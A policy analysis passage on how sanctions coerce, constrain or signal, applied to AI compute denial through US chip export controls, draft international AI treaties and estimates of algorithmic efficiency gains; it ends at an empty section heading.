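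If the controls become less effective over time, they delay the target by no more than two years, however long the coalition holds. If the target would reach its goal in five years without controls, even permanent controls delay it by only about 1.7 years, to about 6.7 years.

If the cut is fading, a coalition gains more by slowing the fade than by keeping the controls in place longer. With four years of controls, halving the fade to 15 percent a year raises the delay to 1.8 years, the same as keeping the original controls for eight years. Slowing the fade requires closing off resellers and updating the list of restricted goods, which takes more work than renewing a resolution.

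Some of the delay may also disappear after the controls end. If the target has saved the money it couldn't spend and then builds at one and a half times its normal pace, it reaches the goal in the first example after 6.3 years rather than 7.4. A target that has built its own industry in the meantime may catch up even faster.

A target's expectations about how long sanctions will last also affect constraint, but they can work in the opposite direction from coercion. A factory that takes five years to build is a poor investment if foreign supplies are likely to resume in two. A target that expects the controls to last has more reason to build it, so the controls will lose their effect sooner. Announcing that sanctions will stay for as long as it takes may therefore help to coerce a target while making the constraint wear off sooner. The strength of this effect depends on the good, and it should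 be weak where nobody outside the coalition can learn to make a substitute within a decade.

### Signaling: the day of imposition

A sender states the norm and names the violator when it imposes the sanction, so most of the signal gets sent even if the coalition doesn't hold for long. On February 26, 2011, the Council imposed an arms embargo, asset freezes and travel bans on Gaddafi's government, which was attacking protesters. The episode ended after only 19 days because the Council authorized a no-fly zone. The Consortium judged it effective as a signal, mixed as a constraint and ineffective as coercion.

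Later neglect can undo a signal. In October 2005 the Council authorized a travel ban and asset freeze for suspects in the killing of former Lebanese prime minister Rafik Hariri. More than eight years later it had listed nobody, and the Consortium judged the signal ineffective. Letting a sanction expire without comment while the violation continues could do similar harm, because onlookers may reasonably conclude that the sender no longer cares much about the norm. Announcing the end and giving the reasons reduces this risk.

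### When one supplier leaves

Coalition members are always tempted to leave, because the first firms to resume business with the target can win the best contracts. One departure affects each aim differently.

When a supplier leaves a coalition that is trying to coerce a target, the effect on the target's expectations can matter more than the lost pressure. Suppose the sanctions cost the target three times what the policy is worth to it, and it puts h at 0.05. The required ratio of cost to value is 1.95, so the target should give in. If a supplier responsible for a third of the cost then leaves, the ratio falls to 2, which is still just enough. But if the target takes the departure as a sign that others will follow and raises its estimate of h to 0.10, the required ratio rises to 2.9 and the target should hold out.

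Targets therefore try to persuade members to leave the coalition. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium records diplomatic campaigns of this kind as a way of coping with sanctions, and Libya ran one of the most successful campaigns. In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity declared that its members would stop observing the UN sanctions in September unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial of the Lockerbie suspects in a third country. The two governments agreed that August to a trial in the Netherlands, and Libya complied. They had asked for less because their coalition was about to shrink, which in the model means lowering b. A weakening coalition can thus still coerce if the sender lowers its demand in time.

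When a supplier leaves the coalition, the effect on constraint depends on how much that supplier can deliver. In the earlier example, controls left the target building at 40 percent of its normal pace. If the departing supplier raises that to 60 percent, four years of controls delay the target by 1.6 years instead of 2.4. If it can cover the whole shortfall, the constraint ends, however many other states stay in the coalition. The sender therefore needs to judge a constraining coalition by whether anyone outside it could supply enough of the good, rather than by how many members it has.

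A departure's effect on signaling depends on whose opinion it changes. Onlookers learn little when a known ally of the target defects. Libya's campaign did more damage to the signal because it won over whole regional organizations. In Eckert's testimony, the signal to Libya from 1999 to 2003 gets an outcome score of only 3, because Gaddafi had gathered enough African, Arab and Islamic support to limit the stigma.

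### When each aim is finished

Coercion ends when the target complies, provided that the target can't easily reverse what it has done. A military junta overthrew Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991. The Council imposed an oil and arms embargo in June 1993, and within weeks the junta agreed to let him return by the end of October. The Council suspended the sanctions on August 27, but the junta broke the agreement and the Council reimposed them on October 13. Suspending the sanctions on Libya was safer, because Libya couldn't take back the suspects it had handed over. Even then, the Council waited more than four years before formally ending those sanctions. A coalition that uses sanctions to coerce may therefore have to stay able to reimpose them for years after it has stopped enforcing them.

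A constraining sanction has no equivalent moment, because the target hasn't agreed to anything and would resume the activity if it could. The sanction has to stay in place until the danger passes. Eckert's summary of the Angola case records no sign of concessions from Jonas Savimbi, the leader of the rebel army UNITA. Government troops killed him in February 2002, a truce followed in March, UNITA dismantled its armed wing in August, and the Council lifted the sanctions in December. If the sanctions had ended a year earlier, UNITA could have started buying again.

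The danger may also never pass. The UN sanctions on al-Qaeda date from 1999, and since September 2001 they have not been tied to any specific demand on its leaders. Wachtel (2024), in *Assessing the Utility of the UN's Terrorism Sanctions Regime*, still considers it worth finding out which of the three measures in force (the asset freeze, travel ban and arms embargo) works best and which works worst. The committee in charge should have been able to answer that after two decades.

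A constraint also ends when the target acquires a substitute for what the sanction denies it, though the sanction may remain in force as a signal. The sender can end a signaling sanction whenever it is ready to explain why, because imposing the sanction achieved its main purpose.

### What the record shows about duration

Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that about 40 percent of successes in changing a target's behavior come in the first year of sanctions, while about 60 percent of failures last more than three years. They conclude that sanctions tend to work early. The figures come from the older database covering all kinds of sanctions and senders, not from the Consortium's.

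The two percentages describe different groups, successes and failures, so they don't by themselves show that long sanctions rarely work. Of every 100 sanctions in that database, 33 succeed and 67 fail, and about 40 of the failures last more than three years. Most successes come within the first two years, so at most 16 can come after the third. The success rate for sanctions that last more than three years is therefore at most 16 out of 56, or 29 percent. It could be much lower, but the published figures don't show that it is.

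Hard cases would also last longer even if sanctions never lost force, because a sanction usually ends when it succeeds and often stays in place when it fails. Targets that find it easy to comply do so early, so those still under sanctions after several years are mostly stubborn. Suppose that 25 of 100 targets have a 50 percent chance of giving in each year and the other 75 have a 1 percent chance. In the first year, 13 percent of the targets give in. By the fifth year, only 2 percent of those remaining do. Over ten years, 32 of the 100 give in, 41 percent of them in the first year. These results are close to the real figures, even though no target in the example adapts to the sanctions.

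Targets that give in to a threat may never appear in the data. Early and Cilizoglu (2020) point out that threats also make it hard to say when a case of coercion begins. Measuring from the threat instead of the sanction would change the share of successes that count as early.

Some evidence suggests that adaptation matters as well. Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2013), in *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions*, argue from theory that the target's losses are greatest at the beginning and that its long-term gain from complying shrinks as it adjusts. In their estimates for Iran, a fall in oil and gas income pushed the political system toward democracy, but the effect was significant only in the first two years and reversed after six or seven. Because the estimates follow a single country, a changing mix of targets can't explain the pattern. However, the result may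 not hold elsewhere, and becoming more democratic isn't the same as meeting a sender's demand.

The UN record looks different. Biersteker and Hudáková list the dates and verdicts for every episode up to early 2014. The following success rates group those episodes by length and exclude two that were still running and less than a year old when the list ended.

| Aim | Episodes under a year | Episodes of a year or more |
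|---|---|---|
| Coercion | 0 of 17 | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Constraint | 5 of 18 (28%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| Signaling | 7 of 19 (37%) | 10 of 43 (23%) |

The five effective episodes of coercion lasted between one and a half and five years, with a median of two years and eleven months. The median for both constraint and signaling was two years and two months, with ongoing episodes counted at their length so far. Effective constraint lasted from about two months, in Haiti, to nearly ten years, against al-Qaeda. The al-Qaeda episode was also the longest case of effective signaling, and the shortest was 19 days, in Libya.

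These numbers fit the models in that short episodes were no worse than long ones at constraining a target and at least as good at signaling. But coercion had no quick successes, which is surprising if sanctions work best early. All five effective episodes also began more than a year after the Council had first imposed sanctions in the same conflict or dispute. One of the five is a partial exception, because its main success was getting Eritrea to stop arming Somali militants, and the Council had only just imposed sanctions on Eritrea.

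An episode's length doesn't measure how long a sanction takes to work. The Council often starts a new episode because the target has ignored the old one, which by itself produces short episodes that count as failures. It also tends to begin with weak measures, so a UN regime seldom applies serious pressure in its first year. And with only five successes, there is about a one in ten chance that none would fall in a short episode even if length made no difference. The UN data therefore don't refute the finding that coercion works early, but they don't support a rule that a sender should give up after a year.

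### Why sanctions are hard to end

Biersteker and van Bergeijk observe that senders have little logical reason to end a sanction that has failed, because the behavior they objected to continues. Such sanctions typically end with a change of government, usually in the target but sometimes in the sender. In a 2004 statistical study, Fiona McGillivray and Allan Stam likewise found that new leaders tended to end sanctions, but only in states that were not democracies.

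The argument against ending failed sanctions is sound when the aim is coercion, since lifting them would reward the target for refusing. It is weaker when the aim is constraint, because if the target has found a substitute, the controls no longer delay it and the sender's firms still lose business.

Even successful sanctions can be hard to end. The target may have met only some of the demands, the demands may have grown, and the senders have to agree on which restrictions to lift first, which affects whose companies can return to the market soonest. Eckert cites Liberia as a case where the UN Security Council struggled to end sanctions. Charles Taylor left power in 2003 and an elected president took office in January 2006, but the last UN sanctions on Liberia ended only in 2016. Part of the delay served a purpose, because the Council was using the sanctions to keep Taylor's former associates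 from threatening the peace, but that need had become much less pressing by the end.

Sanctions that outlast their purpose make others harder to sustain. The UN never ran more than six or seven sanctions regimes at once in the 1990s, but it had sixteen when Biersteker and van Bergeijk were writing. Each needs staff, reports and the attention of the governments that have to enforce it. Biersteker and van Bergeijk also warn that failing to lift sanctions after the situation has changed damages the legitimacy of the institution that imposed them and makes other states less willing to comply. In the model of coercion, this raises h for the next target. It also raises q, because that target has seen that compliance doesn't reliably bring relief.

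A sender can reduce these problems by deciding in advance what would end the sanction. For coercion, that means a list of demands that doesn't grow and a schedule for lifting the measures as the target meets them. For constraint, it means regularly estimating how much delay another year of controls would add. In the fading example, the first year adds about six months of delay and the fifth adds only about eight weeks. The coalition can then compare those eight weeks with another year of lost trade and diplomatic effort.

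## Whether AI enforcement would deny compute or seek to change behavior

As of the start of December 2026, no international agreement both limited the development of advanced AI and penalized states that broke the limit. The question of how to enforce one therefore has to be studied through draft treaties and the export controls that the United States already applies to chips. The Consortium's test for identifying aims, based on the demands, the design of the measures and the norms they name, works on both.

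### What governments and companies have signed

The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). When the two met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent mentioned no penalty for breaking this understanding. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety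 Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen gathering.

Six American companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on September 29, 2026. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investment points out that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, but the only thing they "will" do is meet regularly. The accord is weak even as a signal, because it states a norm loosely, names no violator and withholds nothing.

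Some binding law exists. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on companies, but it covers only the EU market. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a treaty between states. It relies on national remedies and meetings of its members, and it sets no penalty for a state that breaks it.

### The US chip controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China on October 7, 2022. A law firm's summary, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, describes the rules' purpose as restricting China's ability to obtain advanced chips, maintain supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the official justification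 as further restricting China's ability to obtain technology that would modernize its military. Both statements concern what China is able to do, and neither rule set a condition that China could meet to have the controls lifted, so a coder would record the aim as constraint, not coercion.

The amendments were typical of a sender that aims to constrain. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that the 2023 rules replaced a limit on the speed of connections between chips with a limit on processing power relative to chip size. The bureau also extended license requirements to 43 countries to stop resale to China. In December 2024 it tightened the rules again and brought more foreign-made chipmaking equipment under them.

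In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into tiers and offered large clusters of chips to those willing to accept safety and security conditions, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. The rule made a demand and offered a reward for meeting it, though not to China, which stayed under the earlier controls. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so we don't know how many countries would have accepted the terms.

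The largest relaxation came in January 2026. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed it would refuse any license to sell China a chip as powerful as Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's best. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for exporters that meet certain conditions. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers, and they may not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely. Apart from the existing restrictions on military and other forbidden uses, none of these conditions concerns what China does with AI or how carefully Chinese companies develop it.

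The stated purpose had also changed. The bureau justified the new policy by "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" and described the conditions as a way to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. This is still constraint, but it no longer singles out a forbidden activity. Because the policy's purpose is to keep China behind, China can't comply with it in the way a government can stop a military program and prove it to inspectors.

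Beijing then refused most of the chips. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported in May 2026 that the approved companies had held back from buying, following guidance from their government, which wanted them to use Chinese chips and worried about hidden vulnerabilities. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25. Three weeks later, it announced that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

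The newest rule, released on November 16, 2026, covers rented chips. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had been able to use them over the internet in other countries' data centers. Suppliers now need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will give companies headquartered in China or about twenty other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of resale. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, which leaves the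 new rule open to legal challenge.

### The demands the controls do contain

American officials have attached demands to smaller parts of this policy. In October 2022, the bureau warned that it could tighten restrictions on companies whose governments blocked American officials from checking how buyers used their goods. China's commerce ministry then let checks go ahead, and that December the bureau took about two dozen Chinese firms off its list of buyers it couldn't verify. The demand was narrow and it was clear how to get the restrictions lifted, as in most of the Consortium's successful cases of coercion.

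Under the November 2026 rule, the Commerce Department will watch for third-country governments that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. A government can avoid these penalties by policing its data centers, so this part of the rule uses coercion to support constraint.

A blacklisted company can also ask to be removed from the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of firms subject to special license requirements. But according to the bureau, the committee in charge adds a company by majority vote and removes one only by unanimous vote. This raises q, the chance that the restriction outlasts compliance, in the compliance condition (p − q) × S > V.

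At other times the United States has traded its controls for concessions unrelated to AI. In September 2025 the bureau extended its restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, it suspended this "Affiliates Rule" for a year, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) describes. China suspended new controls on rare earth exports as part of the same truce. Deals like this show that the controls have bargaining value. But the target also learns from them that relief depends on trade politics, which makes it harder to promise later that relief will depend on compliance with an AI agreement.

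### Enforcement clauses in proposed agreements

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training), keep every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in monitored facilities, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

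Article VI sets a presumption of denial for AI chip sales to states outside the coalition and a presumption of approval for sales between members. Denying them chips constrains states that nobody monitors, but it also implies a demand that they join and admit inspectors, since states that do so can have chips. Scher and colleagues count this access as an incentive to join. They would still let outsiders rent monitored chips in member states, though they suggest the coalition could end this too.

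The measures against members are different. Article VII requires operators to power off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and the verification methods may include switches that let the coalition disable chips remotely. Against a state working toward superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

The training limits would stay until the dangers had passed, which might require years of success in making AI systems safe and a consensus that the methods would work for superintelligence. A state could regain its chips by joining the coalition, but it could not end the training limits through its own good conduct.

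In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) assign different aims to different targets. They expect rival superpowers to deter one another through "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They describe this as constraining the superpowers' "intent". In this report's terms it is coercion, because it works by making the attempt unattractive, although the threatened sabotage would itself be a form of denial. They propose denial for terrorists and other rogue actors, with governments tracking shipments and inventories of high-end chips, using location features built into the chips, and stopping smuggling.

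Proposals from 2026 emphasize deterrence and prohibition more than restricting the supply of compute. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, wants states to agree publicly to punish any defector by more than the advantage it gained. He reasons in part that a future superintelligence created by a defection could read the agreement and learn how humans wanted it to remedy that defection. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June essay in Persuasion, argues that export controls fall far short of the threat and that only an international prohibition would be enough.

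Manheim's rule fits into the compliance condition. If the penalty is k times the advantage V and the coalition is certain to lift it after compliance, a state should stay in the agreement when p × k is greater than 1, where p is the state's estimate of the chance that it will suffer the penalty. A penalty of twice the advantage is therefore enough if p is above 50 percent. But the advantage here is power, and a successful defector could be too strong to punish. In that case p might be only 0.3, and even a penalty of three times the advantage wouldn't be enough.

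The table sorts these provisions by aim.

| Provision | Aim | Target | What would end the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls since 2022 | Constraint | China and other restricted countries | No condition stated |
| H200 licensing, January 2026 | Partial constraint | Chinese buyers | A license for each sale; no condition for the policy as a whole |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Constraint | Companies headquartered in restricted countries | A license for each arrangement |
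| Penalties for tolerating evasion, same rule | Coercion | Third countries | Policing resale and rental |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 (never enforced) | Constraint and coercion | Countries and data centers outside the top tier | Accepting security conditions |
| Chip ban for non-members, Scher and colleagues | Constraint and coercion | States outside the coalition | Joining and accepting inspection |
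| Powering off unverified chips, Scher and colleagues | Constraint | Operators in member states | Restoring verification |
| Threat of sabotage, *Superintelligence Strategy* | Coercion | Rival superpowers | Giving up the bid for dominance |
| Chip tracking, *Superintelligence Strategy* | Constraint | Terrorists and rogue actors | None |
| Punishment above the gain, Manheim | Coercion | Any state that defects | Avoidable by not defecting |

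### The case for denial

Pressure may be too slow, since even the shortest of the Consortium's successful episodes of coercion lasted a year and a half. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would take less than three hours, and a run a thousand times larger would take them about four months. If a breach produces a dangerous system within months, a sanction that persuades the violator two years later has failed, even though it would count as a success on the Consortium's scale. Denying compute in advance avoids this problem because the violator never has enough chips to begin.

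AI chips are also easier to withhold than most of the goods the Security Council has tried to deny. Most of them come from one family of TSMC production processes, which Scher and colleagues believe only two or three plants can run. If so, enforcers would have fewer plants to watch than any diamond ban had mines. Scher and colleagues also think intelligence services could probably find data centers as small as about 10,000 H100s, but that it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

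A third argument is that promises about software are hard to check. A trained model is a file, so a government can delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Chips are easier to check because a government can't copy them, and inspectors can count them, seal them and measure how much power they draw.

This argument has limits, because counting chips doesn't reveal what they are used for. Scher and colleagues' regime would need on-site inspectors and would also have to ban research, since better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. To check the ban, they propose interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Their regime therefore depends on members keeping promises about ideas, which are even easier to hide than software. Martin and Kelly (2026), by contrast, argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and independently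 audit constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. If they are right, promises about conduct are more useful than supporters of denial assume.

### The case for changing behavior

Scher and colleagues put the typical working life of an AI chip at only a few years, but a state under embargo could still do many large training runs in that time on the chips it has. An embargo may not even stop a state that makes its own chips from adding to its stock. Such a state's next steps depend mostly on its own decisions, so the other parties have to influence those decisions.

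If denial offers no way to regain access, a violator also has no reason to return to compliance, since p then equals q in the compliance condition. The American controls on China are close to this case. China has no list of steps that would restore its access, and the H200 decision followed a summit and months of lobbying by Nvidia. No American text offers China chips in exchange for limits on AI development.

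The strongest objection to denial is that it rewards a target for building its own industry. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms worked harder on their own AI chips after the 2022 bans, and that Huawei's chips, though still behind Nvidia's, were becoming good enough for national and commercial use. According to the same account, American officials allowed H200 sales partly to slow this push for independence. Beijing's refusal of the chips suggests that the officials acted too late. China had been subsidizing its chip industry since well before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips.

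The refusal also weakens any future threat to withhold chips, because such a threat can coerce only a target that wants them. By keeping 600,000 H200s out of the mainland, Beijing accepted a shortage now in return for being harder to pressure later. Chinese companies still want more computing power than domestic factories can supply, so the threat retains some force. But that force now depends on the newest chips and the machines for making them, which the United States already withholds and so can't threaten to cut off.

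### Combining the two

Most of these arguments are compatible with a three-step design. Members of an agreement get chips while they comply, and the threat of losing access deters a breach. If a breach happens anyway, suppliers stop selling and monitored data centers power off. The violator regains access when inspectors confirm that it has corrected the breach. The MIRI draft has much of this structure, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have tested the first step on a large scale.

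Under this design, the chips that give the coalition leverage over a member also give that member the means to break out. Suppose a state imports 100,000 chips a year and each lasts four years, so it has 400,000 in use. If suppliers cut it off, it still has 300,000 after one year and 200,000 after two. The cutoff would seriously hurt its economy but would hardly hinder a training run that takes four months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and estimate that dismantling existing chips and factories would leave a violator a decade or more from rebuilding them. They chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI.

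Remote switches would ease the tension by letting the coalition disable the existing stock along with new supplies. The technology isn't ready, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that a capable state couldn't covertly defeat. Political acceptance may take longer, since Beijing was already suspicious of the H200s because they had to pass through the United States for inspection. If foreigners could switch off imported chips, buyers would have a good reason to choose domestic ones. Joint control of the switch might help, but a government planning for a crisis would still prefer chips without one.

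Enforcement depends on voting rules as much as on technology. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can order a short-notice inspection only by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own data centers, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions on itself. To compensate, the draft has both countries run their own intelligence efforts and gives them all the data the coalition's technical staff collect. This would help each detect the other's violations, but it wouldn't produce a joint response.

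If every member has to agree before a violator can get chips again, any one member can prolong the cutoff for its own reasons, and a violator that expects this has less reason to comply. It would be better for access to return automatically once inspectors certify compliance, unless the members vote to extend the cutoff.

Some breaches also can't be undone. Once a state has finished training a forbidden model, nobody can confirm that it has deleted every copy. If an agreement promised full relief even then, a state could train the model, apologize and regain its access to chips. A state can reverse earlier violations by surrendering hidden chips or admitting inspectors it had turned away. Relief should therefore be easiest to get for these violations, but the coalition should still treat them as seriously as if a training run were about to start.

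### Firms, importing states and chipmaking states

Firms are the easiest targets for either aim. The government of the territory where a company's data centers sit can fine the company, withdraw its licenses or order it to shut a system down. In 2026, according to Persuasion, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's most capable models, which forced the company to disable them altogether. The White House Accord has no penalties because the government chose not to attach any, not because it lacked the means. Blacklisting and the new limits on rented chips can have similar effects on a company abroad, at least if it depends on American technology. But the limits are loose by MIRI's standards. The 750 chips that a data center can offer Chinese customers without a license would reach the draft's banned threshold in about 16 days.

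A state that depends on imported chips fits the combined design best. It has a lot to lose, no quick substitute, and data centers that need replacement chips every few years. Malaysia is an example. Its trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, shortly before the United States put the country under a license requirement. A host country can clearly offer this kind of compliance, and suppliers can reward it, though the announcement doesn't prove that American pressure worked. If coercion failed, denial would also work against such a state, provided no other chipmaking state filled the orders.

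Denying compute to a state with its own chip industry can at most slow it down, and how much depends on how long the suppliers of chipmaking equipment keep cooperating. China can also retaliate. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures after the November 2026 rule. China had already shown with rare earths that it controls inputs the United States needs.

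The United States belongs in the same group, a point that American proposals for denial tend to omit. If it broke an agreement, cutting off its chips would require Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to join an embargo against the country that protects them, which is hard to imagine. So neither of the two states that matter most to an AI agreement could rely on denying the other compute. Each would have to make compliance the better choice for the other, mainly by being ready to resume its own development if the other cheated. That threat is credible, but carrying it out would restart the race that the agreement was meant to stop.

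## How long a denial of compute would have to last

A coalition that withholds chips may want to keep a target below a fixed capability, for example to prevent it from training a model that can help design biological weapons. Or it may only want its own developers to stay ahead. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability every year, so a target with limited compute may eventually reach it. Denying compute can preserve a lead for longer, because the leader also benefits from more efficient algorithms.

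### Holding a target below a fixed capability

Suppose a forbidden model takes R times as much compute to train as the target has, and better methods divide that requirement by a every year. If the target's own compute stays the same, it can train the model after

ln R / ln a years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With R at 10 and a at 3, the target starts with a tenth of what it needs. It has three tenths after one year, nine tenths after two, and enough after about 2.1 years.

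| Yearly efficiency gain (a) | Target has a tenth of the compute it needs | Target has a hundredth | Target has a tenth but doubles its compute every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 0.9 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 0.8 years |
| 20 times | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 0.6 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 0.5 years |

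Cutting the target from a tenth of the compute it needs to a hundredth means removing nine out of ten of its remaining chips, but only doubles how long the denial lasts. Leaks matter most when efficiency improves slowly. If efficiency triples each year, a target that starts with a tenth of the compute it needs and doubles its compute annually shortens the denial by almost ten months. If efficiency improves 60-fold each year, the same target shortens it by only one month, because the cap would soon have failed anyway.

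### Keeping a target behind a moving frontier

For a lead, what counts is the ratio between the two sides' compute. Suppose the leader has R times as much as the target, both use equally good methods, and the leader's compute grows by a factor of g a year. The target then trails by

ln R / ln(a × g) years.

If the ratio stays constant, so does the lag, and the denial does not expire on its own. For a given ratio, the lag is shorter the faster efficiency improves. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With R at 7 and g at 2.5, a target would be about a year behind if efficiency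 improved threefold a year, nine months behind if it improved sixfold, and five months behind if it improved 60-fold.

With a lead of this kind, the target gains any dangerous capability nine months after the leader does. If the leader stops, as an AI agreement might require, and the target carries on, the target has only a fixed level to reach. At 6 times a year, a target with a seventh of the leader's compute would catch up in about 13 months without adding any chips.

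### How fast efficiency improves

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI researcher's study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports published estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. Much of that range comes from differences in what the estimates count.

The low figure covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In 2024, Anson Ho and other researchers compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold drop each year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites similar figures, including Anthropic head Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year and an estimate of about 3 times based on the falling price of using models.

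In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that efficiency grows by a factor of 6 a year, as a central figure. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability using scores on 38 tests. To measure how much compute alone raises capability, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at different sizes. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to efficiency. The estimate depends heavily on those three families, which contain only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year and the Llama 3.1 family a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

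The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Using models from 2023 to 2025, it tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach each score level on a widely used index. That amount fell by a median factor of 16 a year across the levels, and by a factor of about 60 in an average that gave more weight to the better-documented levels. Taking other studies into account, the author guesses a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

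A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result came from a few models trained with wastefully large amounts of compute, such as xAI's Grok 3. When the author removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama model, the weighted average fell to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16. The commenter conceded that point but still thought the method unreliable, because its rates for individual capability levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year. Their forecasts were closer. For one capability level, the author expected the compute requirement to fall 20-fold by September 2026, and the commenter expected about 13-fold.

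MIRI's estimate measures catch-up, meaning how little compute a follower needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached. One shortcut is distillation, in which the follower trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 percent of its larger predecessor's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. The same article argues that better training data may account for more of the measured progress than better algorithms do. Its best guess for progress across all training, including the later stages, is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

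The right figure for a designer therefore depends on whether other developers keep advancing. If they do, the target can learn from their models, and a reasonable planning range for its efficiency gains is 6 to 20 times a year. A tenfold compute shortfall then lasts nine to fifteen months. If an agreement has stopped all frontier development, the target has nothing newer to copy, and its progress may be closer to the low estimates.

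A cap on compute may also slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the most important improvements save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In tiny experiments, switching from an older type of network to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about 6. The total gain exceeds a factor of 20,000 when extrapolated to runs of 10^23 FLOP. A target limited to small runs would miss much of that benefit. But the experiments went no higher than about 10^18 FLOP, so the finding is hopeful but too uncertain to plan on.

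### Chips the target owns, makes, rents or smuggles

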